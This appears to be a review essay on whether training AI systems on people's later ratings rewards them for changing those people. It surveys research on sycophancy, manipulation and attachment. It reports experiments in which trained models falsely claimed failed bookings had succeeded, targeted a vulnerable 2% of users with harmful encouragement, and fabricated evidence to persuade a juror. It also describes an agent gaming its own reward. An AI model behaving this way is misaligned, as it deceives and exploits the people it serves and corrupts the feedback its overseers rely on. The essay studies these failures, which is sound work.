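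When influence leaves people harder to please, training on their later ratings discourages that influence. In another of the paper's examples, a recommender can show clickbait, which users enjoy at first but which leaves them disillusioned with everything the recommender shows them. The final-reward objective favours ordinary news, while the initial-reward objective favours clickbait.

An AI can also increase its reward by influencing a person without persuading them. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a human player at first enjoys only delivering finished soups, but comes to enjoy whatever task they do often. Each soup needs three onions and one plate, so a player who likes handling onions has more to enjoy. Without saying anything false or hiding anything, a robot trained on final reward can gain by blocking the plates until the player gives up and starts carrying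 onions.

### What the truth would change

Liang's method replaces a hopeful forecast with what actually happened. Bob's example has no forecast to replace, because the outside world has only one state and Bob's score of 100 is his verdict on what the AI really did. In the terms used for the three advisers, the information effect is zero and the alteration effect is +200. Waiting longer doesn't help either, since each extra step of hindsight shows the judge more of the outcome but also gives the AI more time to change the judge.

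Conspiracy theories are an awkward example, though, because they are mostly beliefs. If Bob approves of the AI because he thinks it revealed a real plot, a truthful account of the evidence might change his mind, and then his rating would fall. The argument works only if Bob would still approve after learning that the theories were false, perhaps because he has come to love the excitement and the company of other believers and would want more of both.

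The model doesn't separate these two Bobs, because θ mixes beliefs with preferences, as current methods for learning reward functions also do. Carroll and colleagues agree that it would be odd to call a change of mind about the facts a change of reward function, and suggest that a designer could score events as the person would if their beliefs were correct. That would remove the approval of the Bob who was fooled and keep the approval of the Bob who now likes being a conspiracy theorist. How worrying the example is for outcome-informed ratings therefore depends on how much of a real person's change would remain after they were told the truth, which can't be worked out from the mathematics.

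In the companion example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge 100 and being left alone −100. Bob's scores are the same, so any rule based only on the scores must treat Diana and Bob alike. If we think the AI should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, no such rule can be right about both.

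The same table would also fit a man who refuses reminders to do his knee exercises because he thinks the exercises cause damage, then welcomes the reminders once he learns that the exercises are harmless. His later rating is the better one because he is better informed. So the same numbers can result from a person being misled, being informed, or coming to want different things.

The table leaves out how the change came about. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on an incomplete description, but say that collecting everything relevant would be very hard in practice. A richer model could record whether the AI lied or whether Diana had asked for the nudges, but somebody would still have to decide which ways of changing a person are acceptable before the model could use that record.

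### Learning a standard or steering it

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that doesn't know its reward function at the start and learns it from what happens, while also trying to maximise it. The reward function the agent has learned by the end is used to score the whole history. This is the final-reward objective with a learned function in place of the person's last standard.

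They define two properties that such a learning process might have. It is unriggable if the reward function the agent can expect to end up with, averaged over what might happen, is the same whatever the agent does. It is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment settle the reward function, so that the agent's actions affect only how much it finds out. Write μ for a possible environment, h for the history the agent has seen, and R for a reward function. An uninfluenceable process then has the form

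P(R | h) = sum over all μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The agent's experience can change the second factor, its view of which environment it is in, but nothing the agent does can change the first, the right reward function for each environment. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced.

In the running example, a child chooses between banking and medicine by asking one parent, whose answer decides the choice. Banking is easier to succeed at, and it is worth 10 to someone who has settled on it, while medicine is worth 1 to someone who has settled on medicine.

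| What the parents would say | What the child's choice of parent does | Property |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | Nothing, since either parent reveals the same answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | May change the answer, but not the odds | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say banking and the father medicine, and the child knows it | Decides the career | Riggable |

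In the last case the child asks the mother, and the question is a formality.

An agent can still abuse the process when the odds are fixed. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess. A coin toss decides its colour, and normally its goal is for that colour to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. White and black remain equally likely to be the side it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

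A riggable process can also lead an agent to choose an action that is worse by every standard it might end up with. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point, whichever career the child ends up in. Asking her is then worse by both the banker's standard and the doctor's. The child still asks her, because 9 points as a banker is better than 1 point as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice, and that any riggable process can be made to produce it by relabelling the reward functions. An adviser trained on late ratings could likewise spend a client's time and money on changing the client, even though this is a waste by both the client's old and new standards.

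An agent can also gain by not asking. In a small grid world built by Armstrong and colleagues, both parents would answer "medicine" if asked. An agent that asked neither kept a reward function split half-and-half, so it went to the money and earned an apparent 4.9 points. Under the reward function either parent would have given it, the trip was worth −0.1.

By these definitions, Bob's case is riggable because the AI's choice determines which standard he ends up with. A client who tries an evening class to find out whether they enjoy studying may be in the uninfluenceable case, if the answer is already a fact about them. But if the adviser can produce either answer by the way it talks about the class, the trial is riggable.

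This separates learning a standard from steering it, but it doesn't identify the right standard to learn. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate their method for making a process uninfluenceable with a reward written on paper in an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever reward is in the envelope in an hour can write its own, but it gains nothing by doing so if it is told to maximise the reward that would have been there if nobody had switched it on. The method works with any imagined course of events, including a bad one. For example, an AI can't change what standard Bob would have after a month of conspiracy videos, but an AI that pursued that standard would show him the videos.

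An uninfluenceable process also requires people to settle a great deal in advance, because a process that humans can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, according to Armstrong and colleagues. This is a practical drawback, since one of the main attractions of rating late is that it lets people change their minds.

### Does ordinary RLHF reward changing the evaluator?

Carroll and colleagues list RLHF for language models among the methods that resemble the final-reward objective. Here they treat each token, a word or part of a word, as a step. The evaluator's views shift a little as they read, and they judge the whole answer by the views they hold at the end. An answer can then earn a higher rating by changing those views along the way, through flattery or an authoritative tone. Carroll and colleagues also list RLHF as resembling a myopic objective, which optimizes only one step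 ahead, because a developer could equally count the whole answer as one step.

Carroll and colleagues say that the token reading stretches the idea of preference change, and it needs some strong assumptions, such as that every evaluator starts each answer in the same state of mind. The comparison with Bob also assumes that the person whose standard changes is the person who gives the rating. In ordinary RLHF, a paid annotator often rates someone else's conversation, so the direct incentive is to influence the annotator, not the user.

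Comparing answers side by side wouldn't remove the incentive if an answer could convert its reader. A converted annotator would score the two options in Bob's example 100 and −100, a wider gap than the 100 and 10 that two separate people would give. But it is hard to believe that many annotators acquire a new standard in the few minutes it takes to read two answers, so as a description of changing standards, the model only weakly resembles ordinary RLHF. Annotators may well acquire a false belief or a warm feeling, either of which would still distort their ratings and be a change in θ in the model.

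Training is much closer to the final-reward objective when users rate their own conversations, and closer still when they do so months later. The person the AI influenced is then also the judge, and their standards have had time to change. The training method doesn't have to plan ahead. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender can approximate long-horizon planning if it always picks the item with the best predicted long-term result and its developer keeps retraining it on the results. A company that replaced immediate annotator ratings with its users' long-term satisfaction would be moving towards the final-reward objective.

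The recorded standard can also change even when interviews with the evaluators would show no change in them. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) examines cases where a model's better answers also carry a bias, such as promoting a brand. Evaluators choose those answers for their quality, but the reward model also learns to favour the brand, and further training strengthens the bias. Because developers build the comparisons from the model's own outputs, the model affects what the reward model learns, much as the child does by choosing whom to ask.

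### What models learn from users' approval

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta model on real users' reactions, using the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from the company's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies get one, but users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be active in the second week. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and added it, at two weights, to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the lower weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the higher weight by 28%.

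The model's tone became more positive and bubbly, and the researchers' scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When training put too much weight on hearts, the model began to end its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, which is partly why hearts had been a sign of satisfaction, and the model learned to imitate those endings. The live test counted reactions, so it doesn't show whether any users came to want something different from a chatbot.

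OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025 shows how users' approval can influence a company's decision to release a model as well as the model's training. The company believes that the new signal from users' clicks, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it launched the model based on the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

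The trial used much the same kind of judgement as the training, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to win approval. In its first statement, OpenAI also admitted that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. But the update was live for only a few days, neither account shows that it changed anyone's standard, and users' existing taste for agreement is enough to explain what happened.

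### Finding the few who can be exploited

In the most detailed experiment on this kind of training, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) repeatedly collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users and trained a model on them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to behave safely. The conversations lasted one or two turns and covered counselling, travel bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics.

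Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in all four settings. The model learned to respond to a failed booking by claiming that it had succeeded or by talking the customer out of travelling. In the counselling conversations, it learned to encourage harmful wishes. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

At first, every simulated user would reward this behaviour, which is unrealistic for counselling. Williams and colleagues therefore made most of the counselling users give sensible feedback and left a minority who rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when this vulnerable minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and give them harmful encouragement, while behaving properly with everyone else. The descriptions usually implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the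 chatbot, but the result held without those hints.

This is easy to miss in averages. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original. A developer reading 100 random conversations would expect to find only two with vulnerable users.

When another model filtered out training conversations it judged harmful, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer customers away from booking instead, which was harder for the filter to spot.

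Williams and colleagues show that an AI can learn to exploit users, but not that it lastingly changes them. Their prompts fixed how each simulated user would rate, and the vulnerable users were ready to reward bad advice before the AI had said anything. In the dynamic-reward model's terms, the AI learned to detect θ but not to change it. When a booking failed, the user rated the AI without knowing it, and a user who later turned up at the airport would lower the rating.

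The conversations about risky choices come closest to rating after the fact. The simulated user decided whether to take the risk, had a good experience if they did, and then rated the AI. Training greatly increased the share who took the risk. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, but it shows how training can reward harmful advice when the user rates it after an early good outcome and before the harm. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, which would give the AI more opportunity to change a user, and saw no clear increase in harm. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence about what a better method would find.

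Williams and colleagues argue that paid annotators are harder to exploit than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it. Users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, so the model knows most about the same people whose late ratings best reflect how its advice turned out.

Results from simulated users may also misstate the size of any effect on real people. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared the two groups and found the simulated users more sycophantic and more alike. A tactic that works on one simulated user will probably work on most of the others, so a model can learn it more easily in training.

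### Paying a model to change someone's mind

In a newer experiment, Wei, Desai and colleagues rewarded the change itself (*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, 2026). They used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey, with a small language model as the prosecutor and a larger one as the juror. The prosecutor received a fixed list of evidence and had three turns to argue for conviction. After each turn the juror reported a probability of convicting. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for answering in the right format.

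The researchers trained two prosecutors for 100 steps and tested them on 100 cases held back from training. These are the average rises in a sceptical juror's probability, which started at 0.1.

| Prosecutor | Rise before training | Rise after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.37 | 0.86 |

After training, both prosecutors could bring a juror who began at 10% to about 96%. They also invented more evidence: with this sceptical juror, fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Nearly all of the sceptical juror's cases contained false information after training, compared with 73% for a juror who started at 50%. The models also fabricated more claims in simulated house sales and nutrition advice, which they had not been trained on.

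Wei and colleagues measured how strongly each of 42 tactics was associated with a larger change in the juror's belief, adjusting for the difficulty of the case. Misrepresentation and false information had among the strongest associations, but so did some legitimate tactics, including logical argument. The reward depended on how much the juror's belief changed, regardless of how the prosecutor changed it. The same failure to distinguish between methods makes Bob and Diana look alike. Adding guidance on acceptable tactics, some clean examples and a penalty for bad tactics gave a better balance between persuasion and honesty.

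This is good evidence that current training methods can teach a model to change a judge when the change is rewarded. But the training rewarded the change directly. It would be much harder for a model trained on late ratings to learn from noisy feedback that changing people leads to better ratings, because the effect would emerge over months and among many other influences.

The prosecutors also changed the juror's beliefs, partly with evidence that checking the trial record would expose. A juror who checked would have reason to take the conviction back. If the prosecutors had instead lowered the juror's standard for how much proof a conviction needs, the juror could have read the whole record and still convicted.

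## Do people change in ways that raise their ratings of an AI?

The juror in the Old Bailey experiment and the users in Williams and colleagues' experiments were language models. Late ratings from real people reward an AI for changing them only if contact with the AI changes what they care about and that change makes them rate the AI higher. Researchers have good evidence that chatbots change people in some ways, and that people give high ratings to some chatbots that serve them badly. They have rarely tested whether the changes cause the high ratings.

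Four kinds of change could raise a person's rating of an AI. After talking to a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister, a woman may think her sister started it (a change in belief), feel better (mood), want to keep talking to this chatbot (attachment), or no longer think that people who behave badly owe their relatives an apology (standard). But learning the truth about the quarrel can correct a false belief, and a good mood will usually have passed before she gives a late rating. Attachment is harder to classify, because it becomes part of her standard if she gives the advice extra credit out of fondness for the chatbot, but not if she just wants to chat again.

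### Being told you are right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States on the effects of a chatbot taking the user's side in a conflict. They reported two of the experiments in an October 2025 preprint and published all three in *Science* in March 2026, as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had decided that the person asking had behaved badly. Participants then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of the behaviour. In the third experiment, people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and justified or as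 the opposite. The table shows how far the two groups differed afterwards, on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

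Participants also rated the quality of the approving replies higher, by 9% in the live chat and by about 15% in one of the other experiments. They trusted the approving AI more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

Cheng and colleagues found that the same replies both changed people and received higher ratings. But people like agreement, which could explain the higher ratings even if nobody had changed. One result suggests that people's approval of a reply can rise without the reply influencing them more. Participants rated a reply's quality 0.64 points higher when the researchers told them it came from a person than when the same reply had an AI label, but the label made no significant difference to how far the reply moved their judgement of the conflict.

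It also isn't clear whether people's beliefs or their standards changed, because the experiments didn't separate the two. Someone who feels more in the right may have a new view of what happened, or may expect less of themselves. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. This fits a change in belief, because people who never hear the other side have less reason to apologise.

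Cheng and colleagues' experiments also lacked a neutral condition and measured people's views only after the exchange. A one-point gap could mean that approval made people surer of themselves, that disapproval made them less sure, or both. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one, using a second model to strip validating language from the neutral replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person more, or make them less willing to take that person's perspective. These aren't quite the outcomes Cheng and colleagues measured, but the result suggests that some of the gap in their experiments came from the disapproving AI.

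### Wanting more and liking it less

Months of use could change people more than one conversation does. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 people talked to it once and answered questions a month later.

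To control how much the AI behaved like a friend, the researchers used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to make it warmer, chattier and more personal, or subtracted to make it colder and more formal. Each participant talked to one of five versions throughout. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or political questions.

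In the first session, participants rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because participants found the friendly versions less engaging than they had at first and the cold ones more so. They rated friendly and cold versions about equally helpful throughout the month.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when conversations ended, and their ratings rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster for the friendly ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, so it may partly reflect that people were about to lose daily access as the trial ended. At the end, users of the friendly versions were also 5.8 points keener to seek AI companionship in future, while a single conversation had no detectable effect on this a month later.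 About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less.

Given these results, it matters which late rating a developer uses. Training on how engaging people found the AI after four weeks, rather than at the start, would have removed most of the reward for friendliness. Training on helpfulness would have given friendliness almost no reward in any week. But training on whether people wanted to come back would have rewarded the attachment that grew during the trial. People's wish to return grew while their satisfaction fell, even though companies often treat return visits as a sign of satisfaction.

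In the same trial, the friendly versions improved people's mood during a conversation by about 2.5 points more than the cold ones did, but this benefit shrank over the month and didn't carry over into emotional or social health. Users of the friendly versions also became 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious. It is unknown whether that belief made them rate the AI more generously, but helpfulness ratings didn't rise with it.

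Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people in the United States. Participants had twelve conversations about personal decisions with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, except for a control group, which had none. People rated the sycophantic AI as more helpful than the neutral one and felt better after using it. They also felt increasingly understood by it, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations. In the trial run by Kirk and colleagues, a similar measure fell by 1.7 points a week. The trials used different models and topics, so the disagreement may not mean much, but it is a reason to doubt simple accounts of how people's feelings about a chatbot develop.

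Feeling understood was the only rating of individual conversations that rose over the three weeks. If the sycophantic AI had been making its users more generous judges, we might expect their helpfulness ratings to rise too. They didn't, although boredom could have hidden a small effect.

The closest thing to a change of standard in this trial was in how people rated their real-life social contact. Users of the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with it at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral AI, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The two groups spent about as much time with others and felt about as understood by them. Users of the sycophantic AI may therefore have had much the same social lives but a higher standard for a satisfying conversation, which is the interpretation Ibrahim and colleagues favour. In their analysis, about 41% of the drop in satisfaction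 was mediated by the shrinking gap between how understood people felt by others and by the AI.

This exploratory result relied on self-reports, and the surveys may have missed changes in the quality of people's conversations. A higher bar for friends wouldn't directly raise anyone's rating of an AI, but it could make the AI look better by comparison. Users were more willing to seek advice from friends and family than from the AI, but the gap was smaller for users of the sycophantic AI than for users of the neutral one.

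### Who chooses an AI, and how they rate it

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran two experiments in which participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute chat. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose one next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

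The group sizes show that most of this apparently large effect of talking to an AI came from the people who had talked to a human. Before the chat, about 68% of the AI group preferred an AI, so their overall preference hardly moved. In the human group, the share fell from about 62% to 45.5%. One likely reason is that people found the stranger much less judgmental than they had expected.

A 28-day study in the same paper, run with OpenAI, gives better evidence that AI use changes preferences. Among the 981 people in the analysis, the share who would choose an AI for personal matters rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (People could pick both.) The researchers randomly assigned conversation topics, and preference for AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people who discussed personal matters and fell by 1.2 among those who discussed impersonal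 ones. The analysis left out those of the 2,539 people enrolled who dropped out or rarely used the chatbot, so it may overstate the effect on a typical user.

This change doesn't have to involve a new standard. In the five-minute experiments, people came away thinking that AI gives better emotional support than they had expected. Someone who finds a chatbot more supportive than expected has learned something about chatbots, but may still want the same kind of support as before.

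Shi and colleagues also found that people who had wanted an AI and got one rated its empathy more highly than people who had wanted a human but got an AI. The researchers had another model code the empathy in the AI's replies, and this coding showed no difference between the two groups. This suggests that contact with an AI could raise its later ratings, because people who use it become more inclined to choose it and people who choose it rate it more generously. But nobody followed the same participants through both steps. The people who wanted an AI from the start also held different beliefs about AI from the others, so people who come to prefer an AI through experience may not rate it the same way.

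### High ratings without a changed rater

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed one to put accuracy ahead of agreement, gave one no special instructions, and instructed two to be sycophantic to different degrees. In a test where a user kept pushing wrong answers, the accuracy-first version finished with 81.9% of its answers right, the default version with 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version with 8.7%.

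The researchers then had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, participants gave the accurate version 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version, and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the default version. People liked the accurate version less, but the others did not appear to change their minds more often. Participants changed their opinions in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions.

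With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed modest differences in opinion change. The instructions changed both the disagreement and the way the AI expressed it, so we can't tell which of the two people disliked. Nobody checked whether the accurate AI was actually more accurate in these discussions. A separate group of 198 people used the same versions to improve emails, and the finished emails didn't differ detectably in quality.

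Ibrahim and colleagues got a similar result by letting people choose. After three short exchanges with each of a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, 54.6% of 500 participants wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. Those participants said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful. People presumably already had these preferences, since a few minutes of chat is little time to form new ones. A high rating for a sycophantic AI is therefore weak evidence that it has changed anyone.

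### A standard that rose

The best evidence that people's standards for AI change comes from a case where ratings fell. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Voters can pick a winner, declare a tie or call both answers bad. They kept only votes on models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024, such as dated versions that companies promise not to update.

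Over the whole period, voters rated both answers as bad in about 17% of these votes. For the same pair of models, that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Different people joining the site didn't explain the rise, because it was 1.90 points a month when the researchers compared voters with their own earlier votes, and 2.30 points when they compared the same voter's judgements of the same pair. As far as the researchers could tell from the records, harder questions didn't explain it either.

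Chen and colleagues describe such a vote with a simple rule. If q_a and q_b are the quality the voter sees in the two answers and r is the lowest quality the voter will accept, then

"Both are bad" if max(q_a, q_b) < r

More of these votes could mean that r has gone up, which is a change of standard, or that voters have learned to spot mistakes, which lowers q for the same answers. We can't tell from the votes which explanation is right or what caused the change, though contact with better models is an obvious possible cause. New voters were also harsher the later they arrived, so using the site can't be the whole cause.

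The change affected some kinds of rating more than others. Voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about as often in August 2024 as in January. A reward model trained on these choices would have learned much the same ranking, because lowering every score equally doesn't change how the scores compare. But a developer who counted thumbs-down clicks might have concluded that an unchanged model was getting worse.

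This shows that ratings of an unchanged AI can shift a lot over a year because the raters have changed. But this change would not reward an AI for influencing its raters, because these voters became harder to please, and nothing suggests that the particular models they rated caused this.

The table sets out which kinds of change each study supports. A dash means that it offers no evidence either way.

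| Study | Belief | Mood | Attachment | Standard | Rating of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Surer of being right | – | More trust, keener to return | Possible, but not separated from belief | Higher for the approving AI |
| Kirk and colleagues | More belief in AI consciousness | Brief lift, then fading | Grew over four weeks | – | Lead in engagement shrank, helpfulness stable |
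| Ibrahim and colleagues | No clear gain in certainty over the neutral AI | Better after each chat | More inclined to ask the AI for advice | Possibly higher for human contact | Higher for the sycophantic AI, but not rising |
| Shi and colleagues | AI gives better support than expected | – | More would choose an AI | Possible, but not separated from belief | Higher from people who had chosen an AI |
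| Naveed and Fain | Opinions changed equally often | – | – | – | Lower for the accurate AI |
| Chen and colleagues | – | – | – | Higher, or closer scrutiny | Lower over time |

### Would people notice a change in themselves?

If people could tell when an AI had changed their standard, a developer could ask them and discount the ratings of those who said yes. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this would work. Fifty people read pairs of AI replies and chose the better one, as in a normal rating task. Four times each, they were shown the rejected reply on the next page, told they had chosen it, and asked to explain why.

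People didn't notice the swap in 91% of these 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four swaps. One person picked a sensible answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then was shown a different, partly wrong answer and praised it for being specific and accurate. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier experiments found that people missed swaps at a similar rate when choosing between photographs of faces.

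But Wu tested whether people notice a false record of a choice they made moments ago, which doesn't require their standards to have changed. The participants may also have cared little which reply won. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, not much better than chance. People notice more swaps when the subject matters to them. In the experiments on moral attitudes that Wu cites, they caught between a third and a half of the swaps. Someone whose view of their career had changed over a year might notice the change, or might find it harder to detect than a sudden one.

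An AI could also change people through choice blindness. Wu cites experiments in which people who accepted a swapped face preferred it in later choices, and others in which reversing people's answers to a political survey shifted how they intended to vote. So an adviser that told a client "you've always said that money matters less to you" might help make it true, and the client might sincerely deny having changed.

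People may fail to notice an AI's influence even when they know it is likely to flatter them. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants described the approving and disapproving AIs as objective at about the same rate. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says in Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* that users know models flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic.

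### The protests over GPT-4o

Some people have wondered whether a chatbot has already changed its users enough to make them defend it. In August 2025, four months after withdrawing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced the whole model with GPT-5 as the default in ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Some described the old model as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and the new ones as cold and soulless. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the backlash led OpenAI to temporarily bring GPT-4o back for paying users.

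The same paper cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional closeness can lead its users to oppose its retirement. If that happened here, users approved of the AI partly because of what it had done to them, much as in the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

People can also object to losing a tool that suits them without the tool having changed what they want. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed the GPT-4o protests and found two main sources of resistance. Many users had become attached to the model, but many had also built their work around it and found that its replacement did the job less well. When users then lost the choice of model, their private complaints became a public protest about fairness.

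*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted the protest posts by theme. About 15% described experiences with GPT-4o, 11% dealt with the campaign itself, and 9% with what made the model special. These counts can't show what the people posting wanted from a chatbot before they used GPT-4o. People who post about losing a model are also likely to be its keenest users. The protests are good evidence that some users were attached to GPT-4o, but we don't know whether the attachment changed their standards or whether GPT-4o caused that change.

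### An experiment with four groups

To isolate the alteration effect, researchers would need to vary independently whether people have used the AI and whether they know how its advice turned out. They could randomly assign people to spend several weeks with either the AI under study or a plain, neutral chatbot. Everyone would then read the same saved conversation, in which the AI under study had advised a stranger. A random half of each group would also learn what happened to the stranger. Finally, everyone would rate the advice.

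This table shows the average ratings the four groups might give in the invented example of the altering adviser, whose client learned to love studying.

| Raters | Outcome hidden | Outcome known |
|---|---|---|
| Never used the AI | 4 | 2 |
| Used the AI for weeks | 4.8 | 4.5 |

As before, the top row gives the information effect of −2, and the right-hand column gives the alteration effect of +2.5 among people who know the outcome. No single client could supply all four numbers, but random assignment makes the groups alike on average before they use the AI, so we can compare groups instead. This comparison can't show how much any particular person has changed.

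The raters should judge a stranger's conversation because people rating advice they received know things that aren't in the record, and may want to defend a decision they have already made. Both groups should see the same facts. The design also avoids asking people whether they have changed, which Wu's results suggest they might not know.

Some of the 2.5 could still come from changes other than a change of standard. If the AI had taught its users something false about the job market, that belief might lead them to rate the advice more highly. Researchers could test for such beliefs and correct them before the rating. They could also wait a week after the last conversation to let any effect on mood fade. To check for attachment, they could add a conversation in which an unfamiliar AI gives much the same advice. If the exposed raters favoured only the AI they knew, loyalty would be the more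 likely explanation, while favouring both would suggest that their idea of good advice had changed.

Chen and colleagues propose part of this design. They suggest exposing people to stronger or weaker AI and then having everyone rate the same saved answers. This would measure how exposure affects ratings, but it wouldn't vary what raters know about the outcome.

The full experiment would be expensive but feasible. Suppose the true alteration effect among informed raters were 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the drop in social satisfaction in the three-week trial. With the usual 80% power and 5% false-positive rate, researchers would need about 390 people in each group, or nearly 1,600 in total. They would need about twice as many to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in the alteration effect between raters who know the outcome and raters who don't. Kirk and colleagues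 recruited 3,534 people for their two studies.

None of the studies reviewed ran all four groups. The 200 shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment rated an AI they had used, before and after learning the outcome, but they used it too briefly for their standards to change much. Aiyer and colleagues varied the outcome for people who had never met the decision maker, but the decision was about surgery and involved no AI. The UK advice trial followed people until they had lived with the results, but its two groups rated different advice. Cheng and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues both randomly assigned people to different kinds of AI and collected ratings, but neither team showed them how the advice turned out. The control group in the three-week trial came closest to being unexposed raters, but its members only filled in surveys at the start and end and never rated a conversation.

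## Can a person learn how things turned out and remain the same judge?

In the four-group experiment, the outcome is information that researchers can give to some raters and withhold from others. This works for a television, because a shopper who learns that the set isn't 8K still wants the same things from one.

Other outcomes are harder to pass on. Suppose a man starts therapy because he can no longer keep up with his seventy-hour working weeks. A year later he works forty hours a week, sees more of his friends and calls the therapy a success, although it failed by his original aim. He might say he has learned that he worked so hard because he was afraid of disappointing his father. But if the therapist had told him this in the first session, he might have agreed and gone back to working as before.

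Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls experiences like the man's revelatory. In a passage that Villiger (2024) quotes in *Transformative Experience*, Sobel describes people who knew the facts all along but had "previously been dead to the import that we now find in them". The man's new rating seems to come from both learning and a change of standard, and it isn't obvious that anyone could separate the two.

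### Outcomes a person has to live through

The philosopher L. A. Paul distinguishes two ways an experience can transform someone, either of which can happen without the other. Friedman (2015) quotes both definitions in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something they could not have learned without that kind of experience. It is personally transformative if it changes their point of view enough to revise their core preferences or how they experience being themselves.

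| Experience | Teaches what only experience can | Changes the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Reading that a television isn't 8K | No | No |
| Tasting Vegemite for the first time | Yes | No |
| Taking a pill that replaces one's deepest attachments | No | Yes |
| Having a first child | Yes | Yes |

The Vegemite example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* entry. The pill example comes from a forum post, *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, which describes a hypothetical happy person who would abandon their career and loved ones after taking the pill and be even happier. Any rise in that person's ratings would be almost entirely an alteration effect.

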